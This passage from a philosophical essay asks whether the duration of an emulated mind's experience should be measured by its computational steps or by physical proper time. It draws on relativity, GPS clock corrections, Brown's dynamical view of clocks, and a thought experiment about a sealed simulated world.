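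### Time drawn from change

*The Nature of Time* (Barbour, 2009) goes further than Poincaré and argues that duration does not exist independently of change. It begins with the astronomers' eventual answer to the problem of the Moon. In 1952 they replaced the Earth's rotation as their time standard with ephemeris time, worked out from the motions of the solar system as a whole.

Barbour shows how this works with two snapshots of the solar system, taken in quick succession by someone without a clock. Let mᵢ be the mass of each body and δdᵢ the distance it moves between the snapshots. Let E be the total energy, which stays constant, and V the part of it that comes from the bodies' gravitational attraction. The time between the snapshots is then

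δt = √( Σ mᵢ(δdᵢ)² / 2(E − V) )

The right-hand side contains masses, distances and energies, but no clock reading. Suppose, for example, that a comet moves around a fixed Sun. It travels 10 kilometres between one pair of snapshots, when it is far from the Sun, and 50 kilometres between another pair, when it is close. If E − V, the comet's energy of motion, is 25 times as large in the second case, its square root is five times as large, which cancels the extra distance and makes the two time intervals equal.

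Any other isolated group of bodies would give the same result, apart from a constant ratio. Barbour says such systems march in step, and this is what makes them good clocks. Since nothing smaller than the universe is perfectly isolated, he concludes that only the universe is a perfect clock. *The Problem of Time and Quantum Cosmology* (2011) disputes his explanation of why clocks march in step, and notes that his view adds nothing to how astronomers calculate ephemeris time.

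Rovelli also wants to remove time from the foundations of physics. General relativity predicts which reading of a satellite's clock goes with each reading of a clock on the ground whenever the satellite passes overhead. We can treat either reading as a function of the other, and we have no special reason to call either one the time. *Change in Hamiltonian General Relativity* (2014) agrees with much of this, but suggests that forgetting time in Rovelli's sense partly means remembering spacetime.

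These views treat time as nothing more than change, but they do not give every change the same role, so they support process count less than they may seem to. Each of Rovelli's two clocks records the proper time along its own worldline, and Barbour calculates duration from the motions of everything in a system together. To measure time by the steps of one program, we would have to single out one change and ignore the rest, including the changes in the atoms of the computer that runs it.

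### Whether geometry explains clocks

Physicists and philosophers also disagree about why good clocks agree. Maudlin (2012) presents relativity primarily as a theory of spacetime geometry. On this view, good clocks agree because they all measure the temporal length of a worldline.

Brown (2009), in *The behaviour of rods and clocks in general relativity*, denies that clocks measure spacetime the way thermometers measure heat. A thermometer's reading rises because heat flows into it, but nothing flows from spacetime into a clock, which behaves as it does because of the laws that govern its parts.

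Brown supports this with a calculation that the physicist John Bell published in 1976. Bell modelled an atom as a light charged particle orbiting a heavy one, and used the laws of electricity and magnetism to calculate what happens as the atom gradually speeds up. The atom contracts, and each orbit takes longer, by the amounts relativity predicts. Bell explained the slowing without appealing to spacetime. Other clocks slow by the same factor because the laws for all the forces in matter keep the same form in every steadily moving frame, a symmetry called Lorentz covariance.

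Brown's other evidence comes from theories of gravity that contain two geometries, such as the theory Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 2004 as an alternative to dark matter. In Bekenstein's theory, rods and clocks measure only one of the geometries, and which one depends on how matter interacts with the two geometries. A quantity can therefore have the mathematical form of a geometry without being the one that clocks measure.

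*Two Dogmas of Dynamicism* (2020) criticises Brown's approach and describes as a dogma the claim that a spacetime geometry has no implications for how matter behaves. It also reports the philosopher James Read's opinion that, at least in general relativity, a moderate version of the geometrical view hardly differs from Brown's. The issue is still current in research on quantum gravity, where *Beyond the Metric* (2026) argues that a new theory has not recovered the observable content of spacetime geometry until it specifies how physical systems could work as rods and clocks.

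This dispute matters less to the length of experience than one might expect, because neither view makes a program's step count a rival kind of time. If Maudlin is right, an hour of proper time belongs to the computer's worldline whatever program is running. If Brown is right, "an hour has passed" describes how matter at that place behaves, including the computer's own chips.

Brown's view does weaken one reason for preferring proper time, namely the picture of a long pain as filling more of a substance called time, because on his view there is no such substance.

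### What a step count lacks

Brown (2024), in *The different faces of time in physics*, defines a clock as a device that keeps step with the time in our best theories of matter when those theories are written in their simplest form. Some clocks rely on the frequencies of atoms and others on those of atomic nuclei. Different forces are at work in each, yet both kinds of clock keep the same time. Brown calls this agreement a miracle of modern physics, since no accepted theory unifies the forces.

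He accepts Poincaré's point that we choose the simplest equations by convention. But one choice of time simplifies the equations for all these forces at once, and that is not a convention. Electrical processes might have drifted relative to nuclear ones, and then no single choice would have suited both. This is the best answer to the view that the physicist's choice of clock is only a matter of convenience.

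No single program's step count could serve the same purpose. If engineers double an emulation's speed at noon, and we define its steps as equally long, then by that measure every planet and atom slows to half speed at noon. If they double another emulation's speed at one o'clock, its steps give a different history of the universe, which is just as useless to everyone else.

In *How clocks define physical time*, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2023) come closer to the position a defender of process count needs. They argue that the time in physical laws does not track anything "out there" in the world. Their main example is the world's official time, UTC. With no independent standard to consult, metrologists compare more than 450 atomic clocks, give more weight to those that have been steadier relative to the average, and discard the unsteady ones.

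Even if Evans and colleagues are right, a clock must agree with other clocks to be useful. Metrologists would soon discard an emulation whose owners kept changing its speed.

An emulation that always ran at 1,000 times human speed could still serve as a standard, since its steps would keep a constant ratio to the oscillations of caesium. This creates another difficulty for process count, because the emulation and an ordinary brain would then mark the same intervals as equal, and the emulation would only take more steps in each. The quartz crystal in a wristwatch typically vibrates 32,768 times in the second that a grandfather clock's pendulum takes to make one swing, and nobody thinks that more time passes for the wristwatch. Being free to choose a standard of uniformity is therefore no reason to equate more steps with more time.

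A defender of process count does better to also appeal to simplicity. Suppose a person forgets half of a list of words in a day. An emulation of that person forgets half in 86 seconds at a speedup of 1,000, and in 43 seconds at a speedup of 2,000. The law of forgetting changes with the speed of the hardware if it is written in seconds, but not if it is written in steps. So if the right measure is the one that gives the simplest laws, physicists should use proper time and psychologists who study emulations should use process count, and experience seems to be a subject for psychology.

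This argument gives process count a scientific use. But a law can be simplest when stated in terms of a quantity that is not a duration. Milk spoils faster in a warm room than in a fridge, and a food scientist might find one law that covers both cases by counting generations of bacteria. The warm milk goes through more generations than the cold milk, even though two days have passed for both. Likewise, we can use the psychologist's law to work out how far an emulation's memory has faded. We would need a further reason to think that the badness of its headache depends on how many steps its mind has gone through and not on how long it has been in pain.

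### Ticks on a GPS satellite

GPS satellites show that a count need not follow the proper time of the device that makes it. Their signals are supposed to reach the ground with a basic frequency of 10.23 megahertz, or 10.23 million cycles per second. An unadjusted clock in orbit would run slightly too fast for this. *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks* gives the correction that engineers make before launch:

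10.23 MHz × (1 − 4.4647 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 10.22999999543 MHz

The adjusted oscillator completes about 395 fewer cycles per day, as timed by an ordinary clock on the satellite, than the 884 billion it would complete at 10.23 megahertz. Anyone who converted its count into time at 10.23 million cycles per second would get 38.6 microseconds less than the satellite's proper time. To people on the ground, however, the count looks right. The official specification, which the equipment maker Furuno quotes, therefore gives the lower frequency as the one an observer on the satellite would measure.

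When the first caesium clock went into orbit in June 1977, some people still doubted that relativity would matter, so its builders included a device that could apply the correction later. They left the device off for about 20 days, and the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, compared with a prediction of 446.5. Switching the device on brought the clock's output into line with clocks on the ground without changing the behaviour of the caesium atoms.

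Some satellites don't carry the factory adjustment. Launch can make rubidium clocks jump in frequency, so operators now commonly measure the clocks in orbit and broadcast the correction to receivers.

An astronaut who lived beside an adjusted clock for 80 years would be 1.1 seconds older than the clock showed. We would give the astronaut's age by proper time, because the clock's count is meant for people on the ground.

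Suppose the adjusted oscillator drives an emulation on the satellite, while an ordinary one drives a copy on the ground. Both complete the same number of steps in a day on Earth, although 38.6 microseconds more proper time passes on the satellite. The emulation on Jill's ship also ran at a speed that exactly cancelled its time dilation, but here the effect is tiny and the satellite's emulation has to run slightly slow.

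A defender of process count can fairly reply that an emulation's steps are thoughts, whereas the satellite's cycles are only a signal. But then the steps matter because they are thoughts, not because they are the system's own, since the satellite's cycles are also its own and yet keep Earth's time.

### A sealed simulated world

An emulation's estimate of elapsed time can differ from the reading on a watch beside it on the desk. The discrepancy would disappear if the emulation lived in a virtual world with no camera, outside messages or ordinary clock, and everything in that world ran at 1,000 times normal speed. Everything inside, including virtual light, would then move at the pace the emulation expects. Dyson's cold creature could in principle have discovered its slowness from an atomic clock, but the emulation could not discover its speed this way, because the only atomic clocks in its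 world are virtual and speed up with everything else.

This is the strongest form of the analogy with relativity, because the usual reply to process count now supports it. Suppose the virtual world has many kinds of clocks that all agree, and the inhabitants find that their laws of nature are simplest when they use those clocks. A physicist in that world who followed Poincaré would define time as virtual time, which advances by 1,000 hours for each hour on a clock beside the computer.

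Their situation resembles that of the physicist in Einstein's closed railway carriage, or of Jill in her cabin.

| | Jill's cabin | Sealed virtual world |
|---|---|---|
| Time that clocks inside record | Jill's proper time | Virtual time |
| Time they cannot record | Coordinate time in Earth's frame | The computer's proper time |
| What nobody inside can detect | The ship's steady motion | The computer's speed |
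| Laws inside | The same as outside | Whatever the programmers chose |

The computer's proper time is to the inhabitants what Earth's coordinate time is to Jill. Jill has no access to Earth's coordinate time without a window, and it makes no difference to anything in her cabin. If that is why we refused to measure her headache by it, we should also refuse to measure the inhabitants' headaches by the computer's proper time. The analogy is imperfect because coordinate time, unlike the computer's proper time, has the further defect of changing with the frame.

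Suppose an inhabitant of a simulated world has a headache for one virtual hour on Monday and an equally intense one for one virtual hour on Tuesday. The operators run the world at 1,000 times normal speed on virtual Monday and at normal speed on virtual Tuesday, so by a clock beside the computer, the first headache lasts 3.6 seconds and the second lasts an hour. The inhabitant describes both in the same words in a diary. The headaches are equally bad if we measure their duration by process count, but Tuesday's is 1,000 times worse if we measure it by proper time, and nobody in that world could ever discover this difference.

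Reichenbach considered a similar case for lengths, in which a force stretches every object, including measuring rods, by the same proportion when it moves from one place to another. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reichenbach, Hans (1891–1953)*, such a universal force would have no observable effects, and he treated ruling it out as a matter of definition. The inhabitants could likewise rule out changes in the speed of their whole world by definition, and none of their experiments would go wrong because of it.

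### The computer outside

The obvious reply is that the computer still shares our spacetime, so its operators can use a wall clock to see that one headache took 3.6 seconds and the other an hour.

This differs from Jill's cabin in an important way. Physicists concluded that absolute motion doesn't exist because nobody can detect it and they don't need it in their laws. The people inside the virtual world can't detect its speed, but the operators can measure and change it. The inhabitants would therefore be wrong to conclude that the two days are the same just because they can't tell them apart.

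The seal is also imperfect. Brown points out that nothing smaller than the universe can be completely isolated from the rest of it. A stray particle might strike the computer's memory and make a virtual mug vanish, which no virtual law could explain. Stray particles may strike Jill's cabin too, but they obey the same laws as everything in it. To explain the missing mug, we need the physics of computer chips, which physicists write in terms of proper time. A more complete account of the virtual world therefore includes proper time, whereas virtual time does not help explain the computer room.

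Both sides agree that Monday's headache took 3.6 seconds by the clock on the wall, but they disagree about whether that makes it a short headache. Anyone who believes that software can be conscious already thinks that a pattern of activity can carry an experience, whatever the pattern is made of. They could naturally add that the pattern, not the silicon, determines how much experience there is. The physics of the silicon cannot refute this claim, but it doesn't support it either.

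The reply also becomes awkward if we apply it to ourselves. Suppose that our universe is a program on a larger machine. Our caesium clocks and Jack's watch would then record virtual time. Anyone who insists on hardware time would have to measure Jack's ten-year toothache by a clock in a world he can never see. On that view, if the operators slowed the machine for a night, his tooth would hurt for longer, and neither he nor his dentist would have any evidence of it. Most of us would prefer to say that the toothache lasted ten years, whatever the machine was doing. But then it seems unfair to deny that the inhabitants of our own simulations had a full hour on Monday.

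A defender of proper time can accept the first result and admit that we may be unable to know how long our pains last. That is consistent, but it makes proper time a much less appealing measure, since sufferers were supposed to be able to read it from their own watches.

Another option is a compromise that uses virtual time for a sealed world, in which all the clocks agree, and proper time for an emulation that shares a room with ordinary clocks. This is hard to defend, because it can change how long a headache counts as lasting when nothing in the sufferer's mind has changed. Suppose the operators of a sealed world install a screen in it that shows the clock on their office wall. The inhabitants can now see that their world runs fast, so it is no longer sealed. A headache that would have counted as an hour long now counts as 3.6 seconds, even if the sufferer is lying in a dark room and never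 looks at the screen.
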